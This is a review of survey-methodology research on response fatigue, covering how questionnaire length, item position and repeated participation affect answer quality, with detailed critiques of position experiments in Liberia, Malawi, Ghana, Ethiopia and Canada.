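# Survey Fatigue: How Questionnaire Length, Item Position and Repeated Participation Affect Answers, and What This Implies for Repeated Reasoning Prompts

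## What response fatigue is, how it is measured and why it might occur

Response fatigue is a fall in the effort or accuracy of people's answers that comes from having already answered many questions. It matters in any field that relies on those answers, such as official statistics, personality testing, election studies and market research. Warnings that long interviews overtax people date back to the 1920s (Yan and Williams, 2022, *Response Burden*). The findings still conflict, partly because researchers have used the same terms for quite different things.

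Suppose someone filling in a personality inventory has reached item 200 and is ticking "agree" every two seconds. *Integrating eye-tracking into psychometric research* (Casella, Borghesi and colleagues, 2026) mentions standard inventories of 240, 338 and 434 items. Suppose also that an insurance worker processes claims with software that recommends a decision on each one, and her employer makes her write down a reason before she accepts or rejects the recommendation. A required field or question of this kind is a reasoning prompt. She gets through 60 claims a day, about one every eight minutes. Her reasons shrink from three sentences at nine in the morning to four words by four in the afternoon.

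A claims handler who writes only four words and a respondent who answers a rating question in two seconds may both be tired and have stopped thinking. But the claims handler may have found four words that make the point, and the respondent may know the rating scale well enough to need only two seconds. These cases look the same from the outside, which is much of the reason response fatigue is hard to study.

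### Late questions, long questionnaires and repeated rounds

Item position is how many questions, or how much time, come before a given question. Questionnaire length is the total number of questions or minutes, either as announced or as the respondent experiences it. Repeated participation means answering another round later, such as the next month or year. People confuse these three because they usually occur together (only a long questionnaire has an item 200), but they can vary separately.

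If people answer the thirtieth question of a 300-question survey worse than the thirtieth question of a 40-question survey, tiredness from the previous 29 questions can't explain the difference. Perhaps they are rationing their effort because they know how many questions remain. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) compared answers to questions that appeared in both a longer and a shorter version of the same survey, to see whether any decline over the course of the questionnaire was steeper in the longer version. They also note that length can affect whether people start a survey, whether they finish it and how carefully they answer.

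Break-off, which means quitting a survey before its end, is higher in longer questionnaires, but fatigue need not be the cause. Hanson and colleagues quote an earlier explanation, that every added question is one more opportunity to leave. If one person in a thousand quits at each question, and that rate never rises, a 50-question survey loses about 5% of its respondents and a 200-question survey about 18%. We would need to see the rate per question rise during the survey to show fatigue.

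Taking part in repeated surveys is different from answering one long questionnaire. Someone who answers a 15-minute survey every month for three years answers many questions but never reaches item 200 in one sitting. Having taken part in earlier surveys may still change that person's answers, an effect called panel conditioning. Lynn (2014), in *Longer Interviews May Not Affect Subsequent Survey Participation Propensity*, randomly assigned respondents to interviews of different lengths and concluded that length may not affect their willingness to take part again.

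The claims handler's item position rises through the day, she can see how long the queue is, and she will be back tomorrow. Because she faces all three conditions at once, evidence about any one of them applies to her only in part.

### Burden

An older word for much of this is burden. In 1977 the survey researcher Norman Bradburn proposed that the burden on a respondent has four components: the length of the interview, the effort it takes, how often the interviews come, and the stress they cause. A designer can count or at least estimate the first three from the outside, but stress exists only in the respondent. Bradburn also thought that people will put up with a lot if they believe the data are important. This is relevant to the claims handler, who may well suspect that nobody reads her reasons.

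Researchers have admired Bradburn's list more than they have used it. Yan complains that they too often use interview length as a measure of overall burden, and it is a poor one. Yan and Williams describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people answered a short set of screening questions and were then randomly told that they had qualified for either a long survey or a short one. Those who expected the long survey rated it as longer and more burdensome, regardless of its actual length or how much time they had spent on it. In Read's study of app use, which Yan and Williams also describe, the number of tasks people had completed and the time they had spent had little to do with how difficult or worthwhile they found the study.

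Yan and Williams treat burden as something people keep re-evaluating. They distinguish the initial burden people expect when the request arrives, the cumulative burden that builds up while they answer, and the continued burden they feel when they are asked to take part in the same survey again. Only cumulative burden is close to what most people mean by survey fatigue.

Burden, fatigue and poor answers are different things. Casella and colleagues define burden as what the task demands, cognitive fatigue as an internal state that prolonged mental work produces, and reduced engagement as the behaviour an observer can see. A person may feel heavily burdened and still answer every question carefully, so assessing the quality of answers requires examining the answers themselves.

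### The indicators and what they miss

For most survey questions, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers count signs of low effort instead. *The Impact of Splitting a Long Online Questionnaire on Data Quality* (Andreadis and Kartsounidou, 2020) gives formulas for several common signs, and these formulas make the weaknesses of the measures easy to see.

Item nonresponse means leaving a question unanswered while continuing the survey. Andreadis and Kartsounidou compute it as the number of missing answers divided by the total number of questions. This measure doesn't detect careless answers, since a person who answers every question at random scores zero. It also depends heavily on which questions are in the survey. Hanson and colleagues cite a comparison of a 15-page and a 24-page paper questionnaire in which people skipped 6% of items in the shorter version and 10% in the longer. They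 point out that the designers may have shortened the questionnaire by removing the kinds of question that people tend to skip. The indicator is useless for the claims handler because her software won't let her leave the field blank.

For open questions, where people write in their own words, the usual indicator is the number of characters. This is easy to compute but crude, because length doesn't show whether an answer is complete or padded. Interpretability, meaning whether a reader can work out what the answer says, is a better measure, but researchers use it less often because it requires human judgement. Neither measure detects copied text. If the claims handler pastes "consistent with policy terms and documentation" into the field 60 times, the length stays the same and every entry is interpretable.

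Another sign of fatigue is straightlining, which means giving the same rating to every item in a grid, a block of statements that share one scale. Andreadis and Kartsounidou code it as 1 if all of a person's valid answers in the grid are identical and as 0 otherwise. Someone who ticks 4 nine times and 5 once therefore gets a 0, as does someone who ticks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 in a zigzag. Measuring the variability of the ratings catches the nine 4s but not the zigzag. Identical ratings can also be sincere, because occasionally a person does feel the same about every item. A related measure, the share of "neither agree nor disagree" answers, has the same problem because some people are neutral.

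An attention check is a more direct measure. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) used an instruction manipulation check, which hides an unusual instruction in the text of a question so that only people who have read the text will respond correctly. Failing the check is fairly good evidence that a person did not read that text. Passing is much weaker evidence of attention, because the check covers only one spot in the questionnaire and people who take many surveys learn to recognise these checks.

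Consistency is the most misleading of the indicators, because careless people can give consistent answers as well as contradictory ones. If a scale has ten items worded in the same direction, a person who ticks 4 throughout will appear perfectly consistent. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, an experiment with university students and members of a paid survey website, is based on the concern that quick, good-enough answers can raise the statistics researchers use as evidence that a scale works well. An early methodological report for the General Social Survey, titled *Satisficing*, warned that such answers can also badly distort the correlations between variables. Rising consistency late in a questionnaire could therefore mean that the answers are getting better or worse.

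Because every indicator misses some bad answers, *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* recommends using several in series, each for the type it detects best. This is sensible advice for cleaning a dataset, but it does not establish whether fatigue caused the bad answers, because the same indicators will flag a person who never paid attention, even at item 5.

### Why speed is ambiguous

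Response time is the easiest measure to record and probably the easiest to misinterpret. People tend to speed up towards the end of a questionnaire.

Speeding means answering a question faster than one could read and consider it. Andreadis and Kartsounidou set a "scanning" threshold, the time it would take just to run one's eyes over the words, and flag anyone who answers faster. Even a skilled respondent can't answer a question without reading it, so these answers can safely be treated as poor. Above the threshold, response time is a much less clear guide to quality, whether it is short or long. Andreadis and Kartsounidou point out that unusually long times can also go with poor answers, since the person may be confused or distracted, for example by television.

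The practice effect, which lies in between, is faster or better answering that comes from familiarity, without loss of care. By item 200 a respondent no longer needs to study the five response options, and by her fortieth claim the claims handler knows where the policy date is on the screen. Some of the time saved comes from skipping steps that are no longer needed.

Eye tracking, though more sophisticated, doesn't remove the ambiguity. Casella and colleagues tracked the eyes of 25 psychology students who completed a 44-item and a 134-item personality questionnaire a week apart. They took measurements over five items each at the beginning, middle and end. Fixations, visits to the response scale and pupil size all declined over time in both questionnaires, and gaze behaviour varied more over time in the longer one. They conclude that this is likely "fatigue or strategic adaptation", but the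 gaze data can't show which. The study measured gaze only on the response options, not on the text of the items. A student who has learned that "strongly agree" is on the right has less reason to look there, even if she is still reading the items carefully. Casella and colleagues also note that researchers usually take longer fixations as a sign of more effort in a demanding task, but shorter fixations as a sign of withdrawn effort in a repetitive questionnaire. That may be right, but then the interpretation depends on a prior view of the task, and the data can't be used to check it.

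### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why answers late in a questionnaire might be different, and they conflict on what is happening in the respondent.

The best-known explanation is falling motivation, usually framed in terms of the theory of satisficing that Jon Krosnick set out in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures (1991)*. Satisficing is giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. Answering a question properly means understanding it, searching memory for relevant information, forming a judgement from it, and translating that judgement into one of the options. Krosnick proposes that when this takes substantial effort, some people cut it short. They may search and judge in a partial or biased way, or skip both steps and pick something plausible. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023),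 in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, list the usual results: choosing the first option, choosing the middle one, agreeing with the statement regardless of its content, straightlining, and saying "don't know".

In Krosnick's account, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise. Item position matters only through motivation, which presumably falls as the questions go on. The theory therefore predicts that late position should reduce answer quality most on difficult questions, and among people who find questions hard or don't care about the topic. Answers to an easy question might be hardly affected, even at position 200.

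There is no sharp line between satisficing and careless responding, which is answering without regard to the question's content. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) describes careless responding as a failure to read the items or give them enough attention. Satisficers have usually read the question and done some of the thinking it requires, so their answers still contain information, unlike careless ones.

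Another explanation is loss of capacity, in which the person is still trying but prolonged mental work has left her less able to answer well. YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* gives a version of this explanation, in which political questions use up people's cognitive resources because they are both mentally demanding and irritating. People keep answering, but the quality of their answers suffers. Casella and colleagues observe that research on demanding tasks links fatigue with slower responses and more errors, whereas disengagement from a questionnaire shows up as simplified responding. If loss of capacity were the whole explanation, people at item 200 should be slowing down, or at least not rushing.

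A third possibility is that people learn which answers lead to more questions. Many surveys contain filter questions ("Did you buy any furniture in the last three months?") where a yes brings follow-ups about price, date and shop. After a few of these, a respondent can see that answering "no" avoids the follow-ups. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* defines this behaviour as giving incorrect answers in order to shorten the interview, and classes it as a form of satisficing. It is an unusual form, because a person doing this has been paying close attention to how the questionnaire works and may not be tired at all.

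The last explanation is practice, which predicts that people answer faster and at least as accurately. Kraemer and colleagues point out that repeating a survey could affect satisficing in two opposite ways. Answering the same questions again may bore people, which should increase satisficing, but it may also make the questions easier because people have already thought about the subject, which should reduce it. They separate learning how surveys work in general from learning the content of particular questions, and designed a six-wave experiment around that distinction. They found no change in satisficing, which could mean that neither boredom nor easier questions had an effect, or that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

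All four can operate in one person in one afternoon. The claims handler may have become quicker at finding the policy date, less interested in explaining herself, and slightly worse at spotting an odd invoice. She may also have noticed that she has to fill in a second form only when she rejects a recommendation.

### Observations that would separate them

The four explanations lead to different predictions in some situations. The predictions in this table are deductions from those explanations, not findings.

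| Explanation | After a proper break | When good answers earn a reward | Where answers get worse | Speed and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling motivation | Recovery if the break revives interest | Clear improvement | Mostly on hard questions | Faster, less accurate |
| Loss of capacity | Recovery | Limited improvement | On questions that demand concentration | Slower or uneven, less accurate |
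| Learning to avoid follow-ups | No recovery while the person remembers the pattern | Improvement if the reward outweighs the time saved | Only on questions with follow-ups | Errors all in the direction that saves time |
| Practice | The gain mostly remains | Little change | Nowhere | Faster, equally or more accurate |

Neither breaks nor rewards alone can clearly show whether a respondent has lost capacity or willingness. A night's sleep restores capacity but may also restore willingness, and a person whose capacity has dropped can sometimes compensate for a while by trying harder for a reward. Making much progress in telling the two apart would require both tests together, ideally on questions with known answers.

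Andreadis and Kartsounidou came close to testing whether respondents recover from fatigue after a break. They randomly divided 1,090 candidates in the January 2015 Greek parliamentary election into two groups. One group received the full questionnaire of 85 questions, which takes about 50 minutes. The other received nine questions, and those who completed them received the remaining 76 at least fifteen days later. People who answered the undivided questionnaire chose "neither agree nor disagree" more often and wrote shorter answers to the open questions. The two groups did not differ significantly in item nonresponse, speeding or straightlining.

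So the result is mixed, and it is a weak test of fatigue in any case. The break could relieve only the fatigue from nine earlier questions, which took under ten minutes, and people then faced a questionnaire nearly as long as the original. Only people who had completed those nine questions saw the remaining 76, and people that willing may write longer answers with or without a break.

The evidence on follow-up questions is much clearer, because researchers could vary the incentive to avoid them without changing the filter questions that trigger them. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come immediately after each filter question. In the grouped format, all the filter questions come first, so people answer them before learning that a yes leads to more questions. Earlier experiments with questions about mental health had found fewer yeses to the later filters in the interleafed format.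 *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* points out that those respondents might have been avoiding a painful subject rather than a long interview, so its experiment used mainly non-sensitive questions.

The grouped format might also collect more yeses only because some people say yes to almost anything. Counting yeses can't rule this out, because it doesn't show which answers are true. In *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) linked answers from a telephone survey to high-quality administrative records. The grouped format gave more accurate answers. They found strong support for the explanation that respondents learn that a yes triggers more questions and begin to say no, and less support for automatic agreement. They also report that the underreporting does not always occur.

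Checking answers against known correct ones can settle a dispute that speed, length and consistency leave open. Surveys can rarely make this check, although a firm that audits some of its claims decisions can do so for those decisions. A decline over the course of a questionnaire may occur because some answers trigger follow-up questions. In that case, the right remedy would be to move the follow-ups rather than shorten the questionnaire or add a rest break.

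### The people who are no longer there

Another problem with comparing early and late answers is that the late answers come only from people who stayed. Yan and Williams report that people who feel burdened are more likely to skip questions and to break off. Those whose answers would have deteriorated most are therefore over-represented among the people who leave. This survivorship effect usually makes the observed decline smaller than the true one.

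How much dropout hides response fatigue depends on how many respondents leave and how much they differ from those who stay. Andreadis and Kartsounidou cite a finding by Hoerger that about 10% of students in online university studies drop out almost at once, and about another 2% for every hundred items after that. Out of 1,000 people who start, about 900 would then get past the opening and 860 would reach item 200. To illustrate with invented skipping rates, suppose that all 900 skip 4% of questions at first. At item 200, the remaining 860 skip 5%, and the 40 who left would have skipped 50% had they stayed. The data would show a rise from 4% to 5%, but the rate among all 900 would have risen from 4% to 7%, so losing fewer than one respondent in twenty would hide two thirds of the increase.

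A common remedy is to analyze only people who finished, which ensures that the early and late answers come from the same people. How those who quit would have answered the later questions remains unknown, so the estimate describes only people patient enough to finish. Losses are much larger over repeated rounds. In the experiment by Kraemer and colleagues, between 36% and 47% of respondents, depending on the group, had dropped out by the sixth wave. Their finding of no change in satisficing therefore applies only to those who kept participating.

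Some survey respondents who have had enough quit, and others leave questions blank. The claims handler's employer doesn't let her stop at claim 35 or leave blanks, so any fatigue can only show in what she writes and which recommendations she lets through. Survey results drawn from volunteers who were free to leave may therefore understate how much the quality of answers falls when people have to stay.

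## Experiments that ask the same question earlier or later

If a person's tenth and two-hundredth answers differ, the cause may be the questions' positions or the questions themselves. The last question in a survey, for example, may get short answers because it needs only short answers. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to get the same question early or late. The two groups then differ only by chance in education, patience and other traits. If the late group's answers differ by more than chance would produce, something about the later position caused the difference.

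Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones without tiring anyone. Ten minutes of questions about illness may make a person rate her life lower, and a list of savings accounts may remind her of a loan. Respondents also gain practice as they go, which can offset fatigue, so a position experiment measures only the net effect. Shuffling many blocks into many orders addresses part of this problem, because a late block then follows a mixture of subjects. Moving a single block from the front to the back does not, because everyone in the late group has answered the same intervening questions.

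Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put its blocks of related questions in random order. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished the survey. Galesic and Bosnjak expected later questions to get faster answers, more item nonresponse, shorter answers to open questions and less varied ratings in grids. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform than answers to questions near the beginning.

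Because the questions came in random order, the late answers can't have been brief just because those questions invite brief answers. The quicker late answers weren't necessarily less true, since practice also makes people faster. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the shorter answers to open questions, because knowing a questionnaire well doesn't obviously leave a person with less to say.

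### Two and a half hours in Liberia and Malawi

Randomizing the order of sections in a survey about what people own, buy and give away can show whether they leave things out of later answers. Because households are assigned to each order at random, the groups bought about the same amount of food on average. If those who reach the food section late report less, at least one group is misreporting, even though nobody knows what any particular household bought.

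Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, built such an experiment into an evaluation of cash grants in rural Liberia and Malawi. About 5,600 people, nearly 90% of them women, gave interviews that averaged about two and a half hours, and most gave two. Each interview opened with well over an hour of questions on the household and its farming, and closed with questions about violence between partners. In between, interviewers asked three modules of 22 or 23 minutes each, in one of six orders chosen at random. Module 1 covered assets, savings, credit and transfers (gifts, loans and remittances between people). Module 2 covered food and other spending, and health. Module 3 covered aid, misfortunes such as drought or illness, and contributions to public projects.

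Few respondents seem to have quit partway through, since early and late sections both have about 10,000 completed interviews. The survivorship problem that affects web surveys therefore hardly arises here.

### From survey version to hours

The interview software recorded when each question came up, but comparing people who reached a section early with people who reached it late would be misleading. The farming section repeats its questions for every crop, so a household with many crops reaches the assets section late. That household probably also owns more tools, so long interviews would appear to improve people's reporting.

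The survey version was assigned at random, so it has no such connection with the household. Jeong and colleagues therefore use it as an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts elapsed time but has no other link to the answers. They use only the differences in elapsed time that the version produced, not those that came from crops, slow talkers or slow interviewers. The table gives the elapsed times for the assets section, which opens module 1.

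| Order of the modules | Average start of the assets section |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | Minute 77 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Minute 80 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Minute 87 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Minute 99 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Minute 104 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Minute 106 |

The versions that start with module 1 are identical up to the assets section, so the three minutes between them are presumably chance. With only the earliest and latest versions, the calculation would be:

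effect per hour = (average answer in the late version − average answer in the early version) ÷ (average hours elapsed in the late version − average hours elapsed in the early version)

In the assets section, interviewers went through a list of 11 to 15 kinds of livestock, and households reported owning 7.2% of the kinds on average. Jeong and colleagues estimate that this share falls by 0.7 percentage points per hour of delay. The earliest and latest versions are 29 minutes (0.49 hours) apart, so the estimate implies a difference of only about a third of a percentage point between them. The actual analysis also relates differences in answers to differences in timing, but it uses all six versions at once and allows for differences between countries and survey rounds.

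The method requires that the questionnaire version shift elapsed time and that it affect answers only through that shift. Jeong and colleagues defend their instrument with a statistic showing that the versions strongly shifted when each section was asked, but this supports only the first condition. If talking about drought and illness reminds people of a goat they had to sell, the version affects the livestock answers directly, and the calculation wrongly counts that as an effect of elapsed time. The six orders give some protection against this, because when assets come late, they follow food and health in some versions and aid and misfortunes in others.

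The interviewer's fatigue may also affect the answers. By minute 106, the interviewer had worked as long as the respondent, and Jeong and colleagues say they can't separate the two people's fatigue. A tired interviewer may read a list of 35 foods faster, or accept "nothing else" too readily.

### What an extra hour did, and what it means

On some questions, people could name as many items as they wanted, without a list. An extra hour cut the number of transfers, credit purchases and village savings associations they reported on these questions by 26% to 64%, with the largest drop in transfers given to others. Reports of rotating savings clubs, which few people belonged to, didn't change.

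In other sections, where the interviewer worked from a fixed list, an extra hour reduced the share of items people reported by 10% for livestock, 12% for food, 15% for other everyday purchases and 19% for misfortunes. The share did not clearly change for farm tools, durable goods, savings, loans or public contributions.

Jeong and colleagues call an item "skipped" when a household doesn't report it, for example by not saying that it bought onions, which is different from item nonresponse. They also write that respondents became 10% to 19% more likely to report nothing for an item, but those figures are actually the relative fall in the share reported. For food, the share reported drops from about 20% to 18%, so the share unreported rises from about 80% to 82%.

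Reported spending on food fell by $4.12 per extra hour, or 25% of the $16.22 average. This is twice the percentage drop in the number of foods. Jeong and colleagues suggest that tired people also give smaller amounts for the items they do mention.

The spending section began between about minute 91 and minute 116 on average, depending on the version, so no version moved the food questions by a full hour. Over those 24 minutes, the estimated decline of $4.12 per hour comes to about $1.70, or 10% of average food spending. The figure of 25% per hour is based on the assumption that the decline would continue at the same pace. For transfers given, a decline of 64% per hour would leave people reporting a negative number after two more hours. Jeong and colleagues advise scaling the hourly figures down, and they note that their percentages are slightly high because fatigue has already lowered the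 averages they divide by.

A loss of 10% from moving a section by less than half an hour is still serious for a statistic that governments use to count the poor. But everyone had already answered questions for well over an hour before the orders diverged, so the experiment only measured the effect of more fatigue on people who were already tired. It can't show whether reporting starts to decline at minute 10 or minute 70, or declines steadily throughout, and it doesn't support applying these hourly rates to a 20-minute questionnaire.

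### Open lists and fixed lists

Losses were much smaller on fixed lists, which may mean that these lists protect against response fatigue. This is plausible because a respondent asked "Did your household buy bananas?" is reminded of the item, whereas one asked "What did your household buy?" has to recall every item herself.

Jeong and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because they didn't randomise the type of question. The open questions were about transfers, credit and savings groups, while the fixed lists were mainly about possessions and purchases. Something other than the format may make people tire of talking about money they gave to relatives.

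The two example questions they reproduce also differ in how much work each item adds. For every transfer received, the interviewer asked five more questions: who sent it, where the sender lived, whether coronavirus was the reason, how much it was worth and whether it came by mobile money. For every food reported from the fixed list, there were only two, about the respondent's own spending and the rest of the household's. Respondents could therefore avoid more questions by omitting a transfer than by omitting a food. The gap between open and fixed questions could come from memory, the subject or the number of follow-up questions.

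### Respondents who already knew the questionnaire

Eckman and colleagues' work on filter questions established that people can learn during an interview that answering yes brings more questions. Jeong and colleagues could test whether such learning explained their own results. They had been telephoning about a fifth of their sample every two months with a shorter survey of 30 to 40 minutes, and they began to shuffle its order only around the eighth call in Liberia and the eleventh in Malawi. They reason that by then, anyone inclined to dodge follow-up questions knew how and would do so wherever a section came. If learning explained the results, moving a section later should therefore make no difference.

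Asking the spending section later reduced reports of food, other everyday purchases and purchases on credit. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that cognitive burden, rather than learned avoidance, may be a key driver of fatigue. Their phone results are less consistent than this suggests, since only these three of the nine outcomes fell detectably. Four of the other six rose, though by no more than chance could explain. The fall in reported foods, roughly 50% per hour, is also an extreme extrapolation, because the section moved by only about 11 minutes and the fall over that time was nearer 9%.

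If the food result is right, it counts against the idea that people discover the follow-ups during the interview and only then start to avoid them. It doesn't show that late respondents are unable to do better. A woman who has known about the follow-ups for a year may put up with them while she is fresh. She reports four foods and what each cost if the question comes at minute 4, but if it comes at minute 15, she remembers the same four and reports only two. Her unwillingness would produce the same numbers as cognitive burden, even though her memory and concentration are intact.

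Jeong and colleagues also looked at which kinds of items went unreported. If memory were failing, easily forgotten things such as small purchases should decline more than memorable ones. They report a decline in nearly all kinds of items, which fits unwillingness better. Their fixed lists only partly support this, since reports of durable goods, which are hard to forget, barely changed. An extra hour lowered reports of severe illness in the family by 6.3 percentage points from an average of 12.5%, and reports of a death in the household by 4.6 points from an average of 8.3%. The figure for deaths isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of items they tested. But people don't readily forget a death in the household, so it seems more likely that some didn't want to discuss it at the end of a long interview. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations may apply,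 and their evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

### Moving one household member

In many household surveys, one person answers the same questions about everyone who lives there. In *Are we done yet?*, Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2021) randomised the order in which household members came up in the work section of a survey in rural Ghana. Moving a person back one place reduced the number of productive activities reported for that person by 2.2%. Over whole households, the loss averaged 7.9%.

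This design is less affected by the content of preceding questions than one that moves a whole section, because someone who reaches her youngest son late has just answered the same questions about her husband and daughters. But it teaches respondents, as well as any design could, that a yes leads to follow-up questions. By the fourth household member, the respondent knows what she will be asked if she mentions that someone keeps chickens. Much of the 2.2% may therefore come from respondents learning to avoid those questions.

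The losses for women and young people were closer to one activity in nine, partly because they tend to come later on household lists. They also lost more than others did at the same position. A government that relied on such a survey would underestimate the work of women and young people more than that of the men at the top of the list. Besides adding noise, this kind of fatigue biases comparisons between groups, and a larger sample would not correct that bias.

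### Fifteen minutes on the telephone

For *Assessing Response Fatigue in Phone Surveys* (2021), Abay, Berhane and colleagues telephoned 1,109 mothers in rural Ethiopia in December 2020. The questionnaire took a median of 26 minutes and included 17 yes-or-no questions about what the mother had eaten the day before. About half of the mothers answered these near the start, and the others only about 15 minutes later. The researchers then counted how many of ten food groups each mother had eaten, a standard measure of how varied a diet is.

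Different publications give quite different figures for the result. Abay and colleagues put the fall in the diversity score at 8% to 17% in their abstract, and Jeong and colleagues repeat that range. Greenleaf, Diakabana and Lau (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a review of phone surveys, give a fall of 28% in "minimum dietary diversity". All these numbers come from the same experiment, but they measure different things:

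- The average effect is 8.4%. Mothers who answered late reported a quarter of a food group less, out of an average of about three.
- The 17% applies only to mothers above the median age of 29, who reported half a group less. The range of 8% to 17% therefore joins an average to a subgroup and doesn't express uncertainty about the average.
- The 28% is the fall in the share of mothers who reported at least four food groups.
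- The usual definition of minimum dietary diversity for women requires five groups, and on that definition there was no effect.

The results for four and five food groups differ because more mothers were near four than near five. Roughly three in ten reached four groups when they answered early, so leaving out one food could drop a mother below four. Few came near five in either version, so forgetting a food rarely affected whether a mother reached it. The 8.4% is the best single number for this experiment.

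The 15-minute delay reduced the share of mothers who reported meat, milk or eggs by 8.6 percentage points, and the share who reported fruit or vegetables by the same amount. The relative declines were 40% and 11%, because only 22% of mothers reported animal foods while 76% reported fruit or vegetables. Abay and colleagues stress that rarely eaten foods are affected most, but this is true only of the relative declines. Reports of staples, beans and nuts hardly fell. Staples stand out more clearly than rarely eaten foods do, and a mother who eats the same grain every day hardly needs to search her memory for it.

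The researchers also conclude that older and less educated mothers are more vulnerable. The evidence for age is fairly good, because the younger half showed no clear effect. The evidence for education is weak, because the fall among the less educated half was 7.5%, slightly below the overall average.

As a check, Abay and colleagues left the questions about children's diets in the same place in both versions, and the two groups gave similar answers to them. This makes it unlikely that the groups differed from the start. The check doesn't rule out an effect from the content of the intervening questions, because all the mothers who got the moved module late had answered the same ones first. The survey also covered whether households had enough food. If those questions came in between, a mother who had just described shortages might have felt awkward saying she had eaten eggs.

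An effect after 15 minutes is hard to reconcile with interviews in Liberia and Malawi that ran for hours. Interviewing by telephone may partly explain the difference. Abay and colleagues point out that an interviewer on the phone can't see that a mother is tiring and suggest a break, or see that her child is distracting her. Greenleaf and colleagues describe an experiment in urban Ethiopia that shuffled a list of 118 foods. On the phone, people were 11% less likely to report a food when it came later in the list, but the order made no difference in person.

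### Questions with right answers

In all these surveys, the researchers infer errors from the gap between groups, whereas each answer to a quiz can be checked directly. *I Am So Tired! I Don’t Know What to Do!* (Chernesky, Voia and Huynh, 2026) used three standard quiz questions about compound interest, inflation and spreading investment risk. They were part of an online survey about cash and payments that the Bank of Canada ran in November 2020, which had about 50 questions and took about 20 minutes. Half of the 3,892 respondents got the quiz at the beginning and half near the end.

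When the questions came near the end, the share of correct answers was lower by 8 percentage points on interest, 6 on inflation and 16 on risk. The researchers summarise this as a drop of "5%-15%", but these are percentage points, so the relative drop is larger. If 60% of people answered the risk question correctly at the start, a drop of 15 points would be a quarter of the correct answers.

Almost all of the lost correct answers were replaced by "don't know" rather than by wrong answers. On the risk question, "don't know" answers rose by 15 points, almost exactly as much as correct answers fell. On the inflation question, they rose by 7 points. Wrong answers rose detectably only on the interest question, by 3 points.

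This pattern helps distinguish unwillingness from inability. If people's reasoning had deteriorated, they would presumably have got more sums wrong, but they mostly didn't, and instead declined to do them. Chernesky and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person weighs the mental effort of working out an answer against the benefit of getting it right. The effort grows as she tires or gets bored, until she stops trying and either guesses or says that she doesn't know. The model fits, but so does the less cynical explanation that a person who notices she can't concentrate may say "don't know" because at that moment it is true.

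The largest drop was on the risk question, which people found hardest. Among respondents with only a high-school education, the average score on the three questions fell by about a third of a correct answer. It fell by about half as much among university graduates, although the difference between the groups is only marginally significant. Krosnick's theory of satisficing predicts both results. The evidence that scores fell more among women or particular age groups is weak, although the paper's conclusion states this more strongly.

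Chernesky and colleagues raise the possibility that people who are unsure about money leave when a survey starts with a quiz, so that those who remain in the early group are better informed. However, the groups were the same size, were similar in age, education and income, and reported similar amounts of cash on a question in the middle of both versions. None of this directly measures confidence about money, but losing enough unconfident people to produce the 16-point difference would probably have made the groups differ in at least one of these ways.

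Because wrong answers are so stable, the researchers suggest basing measures of financial literacy mainly on them. This would make surveys of different lengths easier to compare. But it would also give a perfect score to someone who answers "don't know" three times, so the measure would need a way to handle people who won't commit to an answer.

### Ratings, and two null results

Rating questions have no right answer and usually no follow-up questions. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a survey for a professional certification programme. Respondents rated job tasks on importance, frequency, and whether people needed to be able to do them at certification. The survey presented blocks of tasks in random order, and tasks received lower average ratings, with less variation, when they appeared later.

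A task could therefore look less important just because many people rated it late. Berenbon and colleagues recommend randomising the order so that this bias is spread evenly across tasks. The overall level of the ratings would still be too low if the early ratings are the better ones. But the later ratings may be better, since someone who has already given top marks to 80 tasks might rate the next one lower because she now has a better idea of what "very important" should mean.

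Berenbon and colleagues looked separately at people who quit before the end, which most position experiments can't do. Late ratings fell both among people who finished and among those who quit, but ratings of importance and need at certification fell more steeply among those who quit. This is direct evidence of a survivorship effect, since the people who left were already changing their answers more than those who finished.

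*Stop With the Questions Already!* (Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against the view that answers get worse later in a questionnaire. Its two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, placed a block of scales at either the beginning or the end of a questionnaire with more than 300 items. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them well, usually a romantic partner in the larger experiment, to report on their personality, attitudes and behaviour. Careless answers at the end should agree less well with these reports, but the scales performed similarly in both positions.

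Partners' reports are a much better standard than consistency. The result makes it hard to believe that large numbers of people were answering at random by item 300, but it can't exclude a smaller decline. With about 122 people in each group, two correlations have to differ by roughly 0.25 before the gap is clearly more than chance, and with 230 in each group, by about 0.18. Participants willing to enlist a partner for a study are probably also more conscientious than most.

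Jeong and colleagues report that Laajaj and Macours randomised the order of questions about cognitive, non-cognitive and technical skills in a survey of farmers in western Kenya, and also found that the time already spent on the survey had no effect on the answers. This is a counterexample to the claim that long interviews in poor countries inevitably wear people out. Because tests of cognitive skill are hard, it also means that difficulty alone can't make a question vulnerable to fatigue.

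### Which kinds of question suffer most

The losses are largest where a respondent can save herself effort by reporting less. If she leaves out a transfer, or an activity when answering for her son, she avoids further questions about it. Answering "don't know" in a quiz also saves effort. On a personality item, "agree" and "disagree" take one click each and lead to the same next item, so she can save effort only by not reading, which is a more drastic step than leaving something out.

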